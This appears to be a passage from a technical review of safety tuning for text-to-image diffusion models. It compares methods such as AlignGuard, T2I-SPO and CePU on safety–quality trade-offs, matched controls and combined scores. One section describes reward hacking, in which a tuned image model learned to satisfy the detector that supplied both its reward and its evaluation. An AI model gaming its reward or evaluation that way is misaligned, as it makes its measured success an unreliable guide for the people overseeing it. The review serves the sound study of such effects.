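Ruan and colleagues also compared the models on 1,000 images generated from Pick-a-Pic prompts, 800 from Human Preference Dataset (HPD) prompts, and 200 from DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts written to test image generators. All models used the same random seeds.

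| Prompts | Model | CLIP score | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Base model | 27.5 | 0.161 | 20.5 | 25.8 | 5.43 |
| Pick-a-Pic | AlignGuard | 25.9 | −0.106 | 20.1 | 25.6 | 5.47 |
| Pick-a-Pic | T2I-SPO | 27.0 | 0.282 | 20.4 | 26.0 | 5.47 |
| HPD | Base model | 29.4 | 0.130 | 20.8 | 26.2 | 5.60 |
| HPD | AlignGuard | 27.6 | −0.080 | 20.3 | 26.0 | 5.63 |
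| HPD | T2I-SPO | 28.8 | 0.233 | 20.7 | 26.6 | 5.60 |
| DrawBench | Base model | 26.8 | −0.014 | 21.1 | 27.6 | 5.22 |
| DrawBench | AlignGuard | 26.0 | −0.168 | 20.9 | 27.5 | 5.28 |
| DrawBench | T2I-SPO | 26.5 | 0.032 | 21.0 | 28.0 | 5.27 |

AlignGuard worsened every score that depends on the prompt, on all three sets. Only the aesthetic score, which does not use the prompt, rose, by 0.03 to 0.06. The images therefore stayed about as attractive as before but matched their prompts less well, as one would expect if training on mismatched prompts had taught the model to give less weight to text.

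AlignGuard's losses on Pick-a-Pic and HPD are too large to be due to chance. Its CLIP score fell by 1.6 and 1.8 points, while chance could produce a gap of about 0.3 with this many images if individual scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. Its PickScore fell by 0.4 on Pick-a-Pic. For two images with that gap, PickScore predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring one about 60% of the time. The DrawBench results are weaker evidence because the set is small. The CLIP drop of 0.8 is only slightly more than chance could explain, and the ImageReward drop of 0.154 could be due to chance if that score varies by about 1 point from image to image.

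AlignGuard lost about twice as much CLIP score on Pick-a-Pic and HPD as on DrawBench and COCO. Pick-a-Pic and HPD consist largely of prompts that people typed into image generators, while researchers wrote DrawBench and annotators wrote the COCO captions. Testing on captions may therefore understate the loss that users would notice. The larger loss could also arise because some of the user prompts were not benign. Ruan and colleagues describe the prompts as safe but also say they picked the Pick-a-Pic prompts at random, and people ask image generators for nudity. Losses on any such prompts would be intended but would still count toward the total.

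Every group that re-tested AlignGuard was promoting a competing method and so had an interest in AlignGuard doing badly. This applies to Ruan and colleagues, to *ShieldCLIP*, and to Yousaf and colleagues, who measured AlignGuard's 3.2-point loss on TIFA. The loss is believable because AlignGuard's developers also found one, and their drop of 1.20 on COCO captions was slightly larger than the drop a rival group measured.

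The comparison between AlignGuard and T2I-SPO is less reliable because the two are not equally safe. *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation*, which introduces the name T2I-SPO, reports an IP on I2P of 13.18% for AlignGuard and 17.07% for T2I-SPO. On the sexual prompts alone, T2I-SPO has the lower IP, at 4.40% compared with 10.53% for AlignGuard. Some of T2I-SPO's advantage in quality may come from removing less of the violent and shocking content.

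### T2I-SPO trains for quality and safety together

T2I-SPO starts from a composite reward for an image I made from a prompt p:

R(p, I) = PickScore(p, I) − λ × C(I)

C is the safety cost, a number that rises with how harmful the image looks, and λ sets its weight. Ruan and colleagues use λ = 0.15. They score both images in each training pair, label the one with the higher reward as preferred, and train with the usual Diffusion-DPO loss. With AlignGuard, the safe image is always labelled as preferred.

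In an invented example, an unsafe image has a PickScore of 21.0 and a cost of 4, and its safe partner has a PickScore of 20.4 and a cost of −4. The unsafe image's reward is 21.0 − 0.6 = 20.4 and the safe image's is 20.4 + 0.6 = 21.0, so training favours the safe image. If the unsafe image had a PickScore of 22.0, its reward would be 21.4, and training would favour it instead. The model therefore need not learn to imitate a safe image that is much worse than its unsafe partner.

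The cost comes from a small network on top of a CLIP image encoder. Ruan and colleagues trained it on 80,000 image pairs that GPT-4o had labelled for harm. They found that two harmless images could get quite different costs, which would have outweighed small differences in PickScore. They therefore added a training term that pulls the costs of harmless images towards a common average. The label for a pair of harmless images then depends almost entirely on PickScore.

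*The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety* lists 8,265 safe–unsafe pairs and 2,495 ordinary pairs of harmless pictures from Pick-a-Pic. The same group's other paper on the method, which calls it SC-DPO, lists 7,000 and 3,000 but reports the same scores on benign prompts. Ordinary pairs make up 23% of the training set by the first count and 30% by the second.

The safe–unsafe pairs may also improve quality, because they come from a stronger model than the one being trained. SDXL generated the unsafe images and then edited them into safe ones, while the model trained on them was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is smaller and older. AlignGuard's pairs come from the same generator that it tunes, so it lacks this advantage.

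T2I-SPO raised ImageReward on Pick-a-Pic prompts from 0.161 to 0.282, but its CLIP score fell from 27.5 to 27.0. CLIP score also fell on HPD and DrawBench, and stayed at 26.6 on COCO captions. Across the models that Yousaf and colleagues tested, a one-point difference in CLIP score went with a difference of about four points in TIFA, which checks prompt following. If that ratio held here, the half-point drop would correspond to about two points of TIFA.

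### How quality training can hide a safety cost

T2I-SPO was trained for both quality and safety, and the table shows only the combined effect on its scores. Separating the two effects requires a control model trained the same way but without the safety term. The decomposition below uses measured Pick-a-Pic scores for the base model and T2I-SPO, but **the two controls are hypothetical** because nobody has published such a model.

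| | ImageReward | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (measured) | 0.161 | 27.5 |
| T2I-SPO (measured) | 0.282 | 27.0 |
| Hypothetical control A | 0.361 | 27.9 |
| Alignment tax if A is right | 0.079 | 0.9 |
| Hypothetical control B | 0.262 | 26.9 |
| Alignment tax if B is right | −0.020 | −0.1 |

With control A, quality training alone would have raised ImageReward by 0.200 and CLIP score by 0.4, and the safety term would then have lowered ImageReward by 0.079 and CLIP score by more than 0.4. With control B, the quality training would have caused the CLIP loss, perhaps because PickScore rewards looks as well as accuracy, and the safety term would have lowered neither score. The published scores are equally consistent with both explanations.

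A control trained with λ set to zero would differ from T2I-SPO by more than the absence of a safety signal, even though the images, the number of steps and the loss would stay the same. (Ruan and colleagues' sweep of λ stops at 0.05.) The labels on the safe–unsafe pairs would come from PickScore alone. Given a prompt for a bloody fight, PickScore will often score the picture with the blood higher because it matches the text. The control would therefore learn to produce unsafe images.

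Randomly shuffling the labels on those pairs avoids this problem, but the control would barely move in response to three quarters of its data. If each image is preferred half the time, the opposing training updates largely cancel, and the average loss is lowest when the model treats the two images just as the base model does. Any damage caused by moving the weights a long way would then count as a cost of safety.

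A third design replaces the 8,265 safe–unsafe pairs with the same number of pairs of harmless SDXL pictures, labelled by PickScore. This control would move about as far from the base model as T2I-SPO does and train on pictures from an equally strong generator, but those pictures would show different subjects. Because each design has a different source of error, I would trust an estimate of the tax most if two of the designs gave similar results. Ruan and colleagues report that a training run takes about six hours on six consumer graphics cards, so an academic group could easily run all three.

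AlignGuard also needs a control, although it has no quality term. The paper includes a version with a single adapter for all seven categories, which could have helped show how much damage comes from merging, but it reports only that version's IP.

### Scores that were also training targets

A score is weaker evidence once a developer has trained a model to raise it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each automatic reward captures only part of what people want, which leaves it open to reward hacking. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that optimising for PickScore, one such reward, tends to reduce image quality, even with a method designed to prevent reward hacking.

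T2I-SPO's labels come from PickScore, which is also one of the five scores Ruan and colleagues use to evaluate it. This overlap seems to have biased the results little, because T2I-SPO's PickScore fell by 0.1 on all three prompt sets. The gains are in ImageReward and HPSv2, which were not used for labelling. But those two were also trained on human choices between images, so they probably give high scores to some of the same image qualities as PickScore.

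The training and test prompts also come partly from the same datasets. T2I-SPO trained on pairs from Pick-a-Pic, and its ImageReward rose most on Pick-a-Pic prompts, by 0.121, compared with 0.103 on HPD and 0.046 on DrawBench. Training on Pick-a-Pic could explain the larger gain there, although the DrawBench figure is too noisy to be sure. Some of the prompts for the cost network's training images came from I2P, which is also one of the safety test sets.

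Han and Lee present a clearer case in their reinforcement-learning method of October 2026. When an image is finished, their controller receives

final reward = 1.0 × aesthetic score − 1.0 × unsafe-content score + 0.5 × CLIP score

They then evaluate image quality with FID, LPIPS and CLIP score. The aesthetic score is used only as a training reward, but CLIP score is used in both training and evaluation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, their method has a CLIP score of 0.30, compared with 0.29 for the best of the five rivals, none of which had CLIP score as a reward. Because the scores are rounded to two decimals, a lead of 0.01 would be weak evidence even without this overlap.

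Even so, CLIP score fell from the base model's 0.33, and by a similar amount on the two other generators. The reward weights may explain the drop. If CLIP score enters the reward on the same scale as in the results, a drop of 0.03 lowers the reward by only 0.015, and a 0.015 rise in aesthetic score would cancel that. Such a rise is trivial, since aesthetic scores are usually around 5. Han and Lee's quality table also doesn't separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, and on unsafe prompts a lower CLIP score would be partly intended.

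Han and Lee tested safety more carefully than quality. Their training used NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service to detect unsafe content, so they repeated the safety tests with Q16, which had no role in training, and the method kept its lead. They could have done the same for quality by adding a preference score or a question-based test that was not used to reward the controller.

Their ablation comes close to the decomposition that T2I-SPO lacks. It compares the full method with one that receives no final reward.

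| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | IP, ordinary prompts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.41 | 14.43 | 0.33 |
| Without the final reward | 0.22 | 18.43 | 0.27 |
| Full method | 0.19 | 15.76 | 0.31 |

(The main results give the full method slightly different figures, an IP of 0.21 and a CLIP score of 0.30.)

Without the final reward, the method lost 0.06 in CLIP score and 4.00 in FID. The final reward recovered about two thirds of each loss. FID was never a training target, so the recovery isn't only a result of optimizing for CLIP score. The full method's results alone would suggest that steering away from unsafe content lowers CLIP score by 0.02, but the same steering lowered it by three times as much before the quality reward offset most of the loss. The final reward also includes a safety penalty, so this comparison doesn't perfectly separate the effect of steering from that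 of the quality reward. The generator's own weights also stay frozen, so the result shows how a quality reward can offset a loss but doesn't measure the effect of preference tuning.

### What ordinary tuning does to individual skills

Studies of tuning without a safety goal roughly indicate where a matched control might land. Fu and colleagues found that plain Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward by 0.22 and also improved its CLIP score. Wang and colleagues report an ImageReward of 0.34 to 0.40 for the same kind of model on three prompt sets. T2I-SPO's ImageReward rose by at most 0.12, and its CLIP score fell. This pattern favours hypothetical control A, in which quality training hides a real loss from safety tuning, but only weakly, because the Diffusion-DPO models trained on the full Pick-a-Pic collection, which is far larger than T2I-SPO's 2,495 pairs,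 and the groups generated their images with different settings.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, tested individual skills in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and in a public version that other researchers had tuned to do well on GenEval using Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. They generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, none of which had appeared in training, and counted an image as correct only if it showed exactly the requested number of objects.

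| Skill | Correct before tuning (%) | Correct after tuning (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84 | 98 | +14 |
| Two objects | 50 | 95 | +45 |
| Counting | 55 | 94 | +39 |
| Colours | 71 | 89 | +18 |
| Relative position | 16 | 94 | +78 |
| Attribute binding | 37 | 79 | +42 |

Tuning without a safety goal can improve one skill more than five times as much as another. The gain in relative position alone adds 13 points to the average of the six skills, enough to cancel a 15-point loss on each of the other five. A similar gain in a safety-tuned model could mask substantial damage to its other skills. *SafeDiffusion-R1*'s gain on GenEval, for instance, came mostly from the two-object task. A safety-tuned model would have to be compared with a control on each skill separately.

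The same tuning made images less varied. Zhang and Liu found that the average distance between images of the same prompt, measured with DINOv2 features, fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. Part of that drop is harmless, since wrong images differ from one another more than right ones do. But FID on COCO is sensitive to variety, so if a safety-tuned model's FID rises because its images are less varied, the cause may be tuning in general. A missing control can therefore make safety training look worse than it is, as well as better.

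The tuned model above was trained with a KL penalty, which kept it close to the base model, and only one of the 553 prompts lost more than 10 percentage points. In a version trained without the penalty, ten did. That version's images all had the same pale background, and different random seeds gave nearly identical compositions, yet its overall score was slightly higher. One reason for the higher score is that the same detector supplied the reward and judged the images. The base model drew "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector classed as a teddy bear and marked wrong. The version without the penalty learned to draw the kind of bear that the detector marked correct.

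Tests of safety tuning could also use Zhang and Liu's method, which measures how often a model gets a prompt right in one try and whether it gets it right at least once in 32. If a safety-tuned model correctly draws a surgeon stitching a wound in 5 of 32 images, and the base model does so in 20, the tuned model has become less reliable, but a user can still get the picture by trying again. If the tuned model never succeeds, it may have lost the ability, although 32 failures only put the success rate below about 9%. Running the same test on a matched control would show whether the safety signal caused the change.

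## Reading a curve of safety against quality

A matched control measures how much a safety signal lowers quality at one strength of training, but developers can make the training weaker or stronger. AlignGuard's IP of 0.07 and CLIP score of 32.32, for example, describe only one setting. Researchers can plot safety against quality by training the same method at several strengths and measuring both each time. The few published trade-off curves suggest that the first large cut in unsafe images lowers quality only a little and that later cuts lower it more. How sharply the loss seems to grow depends on the scores, prompts and settings used to produce the curve.

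### Dominance, and why two points are not a curve

Several settings can serve as the strength: β in the Diffusion-DPO loss, the weight on a safety penalty, the learning rate, or the number of training steps. With a low-rank adapter there is a cheaper option, which is to multiply the adapter by a number s between 0 and 1:

W = W₀ + s × BA

This gives the base model at s = 0 and the tuned model at s = 1, and the values in between need no retraining.

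One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both safety and quality and better on at least one. A developer who cares only about those two scores has no reason to use a dominated model. The undominated models form the Pareto frontier, along which more safety always comes with less quality. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026), which concerns language models, notes that better training data can move the whole frontier, so a curve describes a method together with its data.

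Most safety papers compare one tuned model with the base model, and a straight line between those two points can be badly misleading. On a straight line from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to AlignGuard, stopping at an IP of 0.14 would lower the CLIP score by about 1.0 points. The AlignGuard paper includes a model with that IP, and its CLIP score fell by only 0.12.

Comparing a single point from each of two methods also doesn't show which method is better. Suppose method A has an IP of 0.20 and a CLIP score of 33.0, while method B has 0.10 and 32.5. B is safer, but A has the higher CLIP score. If stronger training lowered A's IP to 0.10 and its CLIP score only to 32.8, A would be the better method at that level of safety, but if its CLIP score fell to 31, B would be better.

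### AlignGuard's adapters merged five ways

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of merging AlignGuard's seven safety adapters. Model Soups averages the adapters, and Git Re-Basin first reorders their neurons so that similar ones line up. Task Vectors adds the adapters' changes together, while TIES is meant to resolve conflicts between those changes. Co-Merge, the method they adopted, picks individual neurons from different adapters.

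| Model | IP | FID | CLIP score | Dominated on IP and CLIP score by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 | – |
| Git Re-Basin | 0.30 | 69.98 | 33.40 | Model Soups |
| Task Vectors | 0.25 | 179.60 | 4.80 | Model Soups, TIES, Co-Merge |
| Model Soups | 0.14 | 69.83 | 33.40 | – |
| TIES | 0.09 | 79.79 | 28.85 | Co-Merge |
| Co-Merge | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 | – |

Moving from the untuned model to Model Soups lowers IP by 0.37 and CLIP score by 0.12 points. Moving from Model Soups to Co-Merge lowers IP by only another 0.07 but lowers CLIP score by 1.08 points. For the same reduction in IP, CLIP score falls nearly 50 times as much in the second step.

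Model Soups removed nearly three quarters of the flagged images without a measurable loss on either score. Its CLIP score fell by 0.12, which could be due to chance with 3,000 captions, and its FID rose by only 0.06. Model Soups and Git Re-Basin both beat Co-Merge on FID and CLIP score, so Liu and colleagues' description of Co-Merge as consistently better than the alternatives holds for IP but not for these two scores.

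The ablation shows that the same seven adapters can give most of the safety with almost none of the CLIP loss. It can't show that lowering IP below 0.14 makes the CLIP score drop sharply, because the points differ in merging method as well as strength. Co-Merge might lose CLIP score at any IP because it combines neurons from adapters that never worked together. With 50 merging prompts instead of 100, Co-Merge had an IP of 0.08 and a CLIP score of 33.34. If those figures are right, the CLIP score falls by only 0.06 points between an IP of 0.14 and 0.08, and the steep part of the curve almost disappears.

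The Task Vectors result hints at what happens when tuning is far too strong. Task Vectors sums the seven adapters and Model Soups averages them, so if the merges used complete weight changes with no extra scaling, Task Vectors is Model Soups at seven times the strength. The images broke down, yet IP rose from 0.14 to 0.25, probably because the classifiers flag some images that show nothing recognisable. Past some point, then, stronger tuning can worsen both safety and quality, which makes the curve bend back on itself.

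### A sweep of β on few-step models

*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller sweep. Few-step models generate an image in two to eight steps instead of 50 or more, because their developers trained them to imitate a slower model. Patel and colleagues tuned one such model, SD-Turbo, to avoid nudity. They compared five preference methods, including plain Diffusion-DPO, DUO and AlignGuard's loss, on the same 800 image pairs.

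Their defence rate is the percentage by which tuning reduces the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detects, over six sets of unsafe prompts. Park and colleagues count prompts in their similarly named score, so the two aren't comparable. LPIPS, which measures how far images have moved from the base model's, and CLIP score come from 1,000 benign prompts. These are the results for DUO:

| β | Detections | Defence rate (%) | LPIPS | CLIP score |
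|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 876 | 0 | 0 | 0.3132 |
| 1,000 | 822 | 6.16 | 0.0023 | 0.3131 |
| 500 | 736 | 15.98 | 0.0074 | 0.3130 |
| 250 | 530 | 39.50 | 0.0241 | 0.3130 |
| 100 | 98 | 88.81 | 0.0835 | 0.3117 |

In the AlignGuard table, CLIP score falls by 0.15 points on a 100-point scale over the whole sweep. With 1,000 prompts, chance could produce a gap of about 0.26 if individual scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. A plot of defence rate against CLIP score would therefore suggest that safety tuning has little effect on quality. A plot against LPIPS would show the images moving steadily away from the base model's, with LPIPS rising 36-fold between β = 1,000 and β = 100. The movement also gets faster, as ten points of defence rate add about 0.005 to LPIPS at the weak end of the sweep and 0.012 at the strong end. Neither plot is enough to tell whether the images got worse.

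Whenever Patel and colleagues raise β in the sweep, they divide the learning rate by the same factor, reasoning that β multiplies the gradient at the start of training. But AdamW, the optimiser they use, already cancels most of the effect of gradient size, so a tenth of the learning rate means steps about a tenth as long. Every run gets 500 steps, so the models at high β are effectively trained less, as well as being pulled more strongly towards the base model. The curve still shows which defence rates and LPIPS values occur together, but it doesn't show that β = 250 is too weak in general. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Park and colleagues found that DUO stopped about 90% of attacks at that value.

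The study's own method, CePU, replaces the error that Diffusion-DPO compares. Patel and colleagues argue that noise-prediction error is a poor guide to how few-step models behave, because these models jump almost straight to a finished image. CePU takes the model's guesses at the finished image from two nearby noise levels and measures how much they disagree:

disagreement = ‖ guess from xₜ − guess from xₜ₋₂₀ ‖²

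Training lowers this difference for the safe image and raises it for the unsafe one, relative to the base model. A second term keeps the tuned model's predictions for the safe image, given its safe prompt, close to the base model's.

| Method | β | Defence rate (%) | LPIPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CePU | 1,000 | 92.47 | 0.0400 | 0.3122 |
| CePU | 500 | 99.32 | 0.0794 | 0.3122 |
| CePU | 250 | 99.43 | 0.1349 | 0.3103 |
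| CePU | 100 | 98.06 | 0.1982 | 0.3092 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 100 | 93.15 | 0.1565 | 0.3103 |
| AlignGuard's loss | 250 | 64.50 | 0.0362 | 0.3128 |
| AlignGuard's loss | 100 | 98.17 | 0.1368 | 0.3099 |

CePU at β = 1,000 and Diffusion-DPO at β = 100 are almost equally safe, with 66 and 60 detections, but CePU's images moved only a quarter as far from the base model's as Diffusion-DPO's did. The same CePU model beats DUO at β = 100 on all three scores. CePU's curve bends back when the tuning is strengthened from β = 250 to β = 100, which makes every score worse.

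The sweep was also worth running on DreamShaper V8, another few-step model, because it included a CePU setting that beats the DUO setting in the main comparison on both measures. The main comparison sets DUO at β = 100 (a defence rate of 90.35% and an LPIPS of 0.0542) beside CePU at β = 500 (95.83% and 0.0834), where CePU has the better defence rate and DUO the better LPIPS. At β = 1,000, CePU reached 92.79% with an LPIPS of 0.0346.

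CePU had some advantages in this comparison. Patel and colleagues chose the weight of its second term partly by comparing curves on I2P, one of the six test sets, and the other losses were designed for many-step models. DUO worked well on ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5, cutting detections on I2P from 291 to 21 while lowering CLIP score from 31.66 to 31.27. Converting the untuned model into a few-step one lowered CLIP score by 1.4 points, several times the drop from DUO.

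### T2I-SPO's safety weight

Ruan and colleagues varied λ, the weight on safety cost in T2I-SPO's reward, and plotted IP on I2P against CLIP score on COCO captions. Low values left more unsafe images, and high values lowered CLIP score. They chose 0.15 as the best balance but gave no rule for how much CLIP score to give up for a given fall in IP, so another developer could choose a different value from the same curve.

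Unlike β, λ works only by changing labels. The safe image in a pair becomes the preferred one when

λ > (PickScore of unsafe image − PickScore of safe image) / (cost of unsafe image − cost of safe image)

If the costs differ by 8 and the unsafe image leads by 0.6 on PickScore, the threshold is 0.075. A lead of 1.6 raises it to 0.2.

Once λ is high enough for the safe image to win every such pair, raising it further doesn't change those labels. It still affects pairs of harmless images, where small differences in cost begin to outweigh PickScore. Some of the drop in CLIP score at high λ may therefore come from poor labels on harmless images rather than from extra safety.

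The sweep could also have been used to compare T2I-SPO with AlignGuard more fairly. Ruan and colleagues compare the two only at λ = 0.15, where T2I-SPO has the better CLIP score on benign prompts but AlignGuard has the lower IP. If T2I-SPO can match AlignGuard's IP at a higher λ, a comparison there would have shown which method preserves more quality.

### What changes the shape of a curve

The choice of quality score can determine whether a trade-off appears at all. Patel and colleagues also trained DreamShaper V8 to stop drawing the actress Angelina Jolie. With DUO at β = 250, a face classifier no longer recognised her in any image, and pictures of unnamed people had an LPIPS of only 0.0351, which suggests little loss of quality. But when the model was prompted for four other actors, the share of images in which the classifier recognised them fell from 68% to 26%.

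Changing the safety score can reverse which model looks safer. On I2P, T2I-SPO has a higher IP than AlignGuard but a lower average safety cost (−7.73 against −6.14), and lower is safer on both measures. IP counts flagged images, while the cost also reflects how severe each one is, so Ruan and colleagues conclude that T2I-SPO reduces the severity of the remaining unsafe images. That is possible, but they trained T2I-SPO to lower this cost, so IP is the more independent measure.

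Classifier errors squash the safety axis. Alam and colleagues compared their two classifiers with human labels on 250 images and found that they wrongly flagged 10% of safe images and missed 11% of unsafe ones. If those rates held for every model, then

measured unsafe share = 0.10 + 0.79 × true unsafe share

and a perfectly safe model would score 0.10. The true error rates vary with the images, but any such floor makes the last part of a curve hard to interpret. AlignGuard's classifiers gave an IP of 0.06 on harmless COCO captions. Measured from zero, the step from Model Soups to Co-Merge halves the unsafe images. Measured from 0.06, it removes seven eighths of them (from 0.08 above the floor to 0.01), and a loss of 1.08 CLIP points seems a better bargain.

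The comparison also depends on which unsafe prompts are used. On AlignGuard's test prompts, ESD has a lower IP than SLD (0.22 against 0.27) but a worse CLIP score, so neither dominates. With the same models on I2P, SLD has the lower IP (0.19 against 0.25) and dominates ESD. DUO at β = 250 on SD-Turbo removed 51% of detections on one set of adversarial prompts and 21% on another. Attacks that centre on sexual content likewise favour SAGE over AlignGuard.

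Two methods can be compared at equal safety only where their curves overlap. On SD-Turbo, DUO's defence rates run from 6% to 89% and CePU's from 92% to 99%, so their curves don't overlap. CePU is clearly better for a developer who wants a defence rate of at least 90%. For a developer who wants only a mild reduction in unsafe images, the sweep gives no evidence that CePU would change images less than DUO.

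### Combined scores can hide large differences

Some researchers reduce safety and quality to one number, which makes ranking easy but fixes a rate of exchange between the two. The Unified Alignment Score, or UAScore, from Ruan and colleagues is

UAScore = ½ σ(PickScore − 19.31) + ½ σ(−2.62 − safety cost)

where σ is the sigmoid, and 19.31 and −2.62 are an untuned model's average PickScore and safety cost. On the full I2P set, untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and AlignGuard almost tie:

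| Model | IP (%) | PickScore | Safety cost | Quality term | Safety term | UAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 35.49 | 19.56 | −4.21 | 0.562 | 0.831 | 0.696 |
| AlignGuard | 13.18 | 18.94 | −6.14 | 0.409 | 0.971 | 0.690 |

AlignGuard produces far fewer unsafe images but scores slightly lower. The sigmoid is already flattening at the untuned model's safety cost, so a large improvement adds only 0.14 to the safety term. PickScore lies near the steep middle of its sigmoid, so a drop of 0.62 lowers the quality term by 0.15. On I2P's sexual prompts, where the untuned model's safety cost is much worse, AlignGuard instead leads by 0.651 to 0.302.

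UAScore also measures quality on unsafe prompts, so the untuned model probably gets some of its higher PickScore for drawing the harmful content that the prompts request. UAScore therefore doesn't measure the alignment tax. T2I-SPO has the highest UAScore of the methods tested, at 0.784 on I2P, but its training reward is made up of the same two measures, PickScore and safety cost.

The SPQR benchmark from Alam and colleagues is better suited to side effects because it measures prompt following on benign prompts. Three of its four parts are

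safety = 1 − share of images flagged as harmful

prompt adherence = CLIP score / average CLIP score of untuned Stable Diffusion 3

quality = (worst FID − FID) / (worst FID − best FID)

with a small adjustment that keeps quality above zero. The fourth part measures how well the safety survives later training on harmless data. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all four, which a single weak part pulls down sharply.

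Alam and colleagues tested eleven erasure and unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, none of them based on preference tuning. The last column below is the harmonic mean of the first three of the four parts.

| Method | Safety | Prompt adherence | Quality | Harmonic mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.934 | 0.948 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.977 | 0.919 | 0.940 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.927 | 0.902 | 0.939 |
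| MACE | 0.996 | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.929 |
| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.843 | 0.724 | 0.840 |
| EraseDiff | 0.988 | 0.593 | 0.050 | 0.132 |

UCE and STEREO score almost the same overall, although 7.4% of UCE's images were harmful, compared with only 0.8% of STEREO's. This ninefold difference changes the safety score by just 0.066, which UCE offsets with better prompt adherence and quality.

The quality score depends on which other methods are in the comparison. EraseDiff's images were so poor that later training on COCO lowered its FID by 217 points, which implies a gap of somewhere around 200 between the best and worst FIDs. On that scale, a difference of 0.01 in the quality score is about two FID points, so the 6.30-point rise that AlignGuard caused on SDXL would lower its score by only about 0.03. Removing EraseDiff from the comparison would spread out the remaining methods' scores.

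Alam and colleagues recalculated the overall score with a fixed FID range and with different weights, and the ranking hardly changed. This tested only the ranking of eleven methods, several of them badly damaged, and doesn't show that two methods with equal scores are equivalent. Alam and colleagues advise reading the overall score alongside its parts.

### Comparing methods at equal safety

Comparing models that are equally safe avoids the need for an exchange rate. A fair comparison could go as follows.

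1. Choose the safety score, the unsafe prompts and a target level of safety before looking at any quality results. Use separate prompts for choosing settings.
2. Vary the strength of every method, including the rivals, until each has results on both sides of the target. A method that never reaches the target fails at that level, however good its images are.
3. Train one more model per method close to the target. With 1,000 independent images per model and an IP near 0.10, chance alone can produce a gap of about 0.03, so closer matching needs more images.
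4. Compare the matched models on benign prompts, with the same seeds and guidance. Include questions about individual objects, and score prompts that resemble unsafe ones separately.
5. Repeat the training with several seeds and at a second target, because one method may be better for mild safety training and another for strong.
6. To measure the alignment tax, train a matched control at each strength, since longer or stronger training changes the control too.

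Matching methods closely on IP matters most where the curve is steep. Between Model Soups and Co-Merge, a 0.03 mismatch in IP corresponds to almost half a CLIP point, more than many of the differences papers report between methods.

Estimating missing points from a straight line is risky when comparing methods. On SD-Turbo, for example, AlignGuard's loss has a measured LPIPS of 0.036 at a defence rate of 64.5%, where a straight line between DUO's two nearest results gives DUO 0.054. At 88.8%, DUO has a measured LPIPS of 0.084, and a straight line gives AlignGuard's loss 0.109. AlignGuard's loss therefore seems better for moderate safety and DUO for strong safety, but this apparent crossing could come entirely from errors in the estimates. LPIPS climbs faster as tuning gets stronger, so the true curves probably lie below the straight lines, which would make both estimates too high. One more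 run of each method, with β between 100 and 250, would show whether the curves cross.
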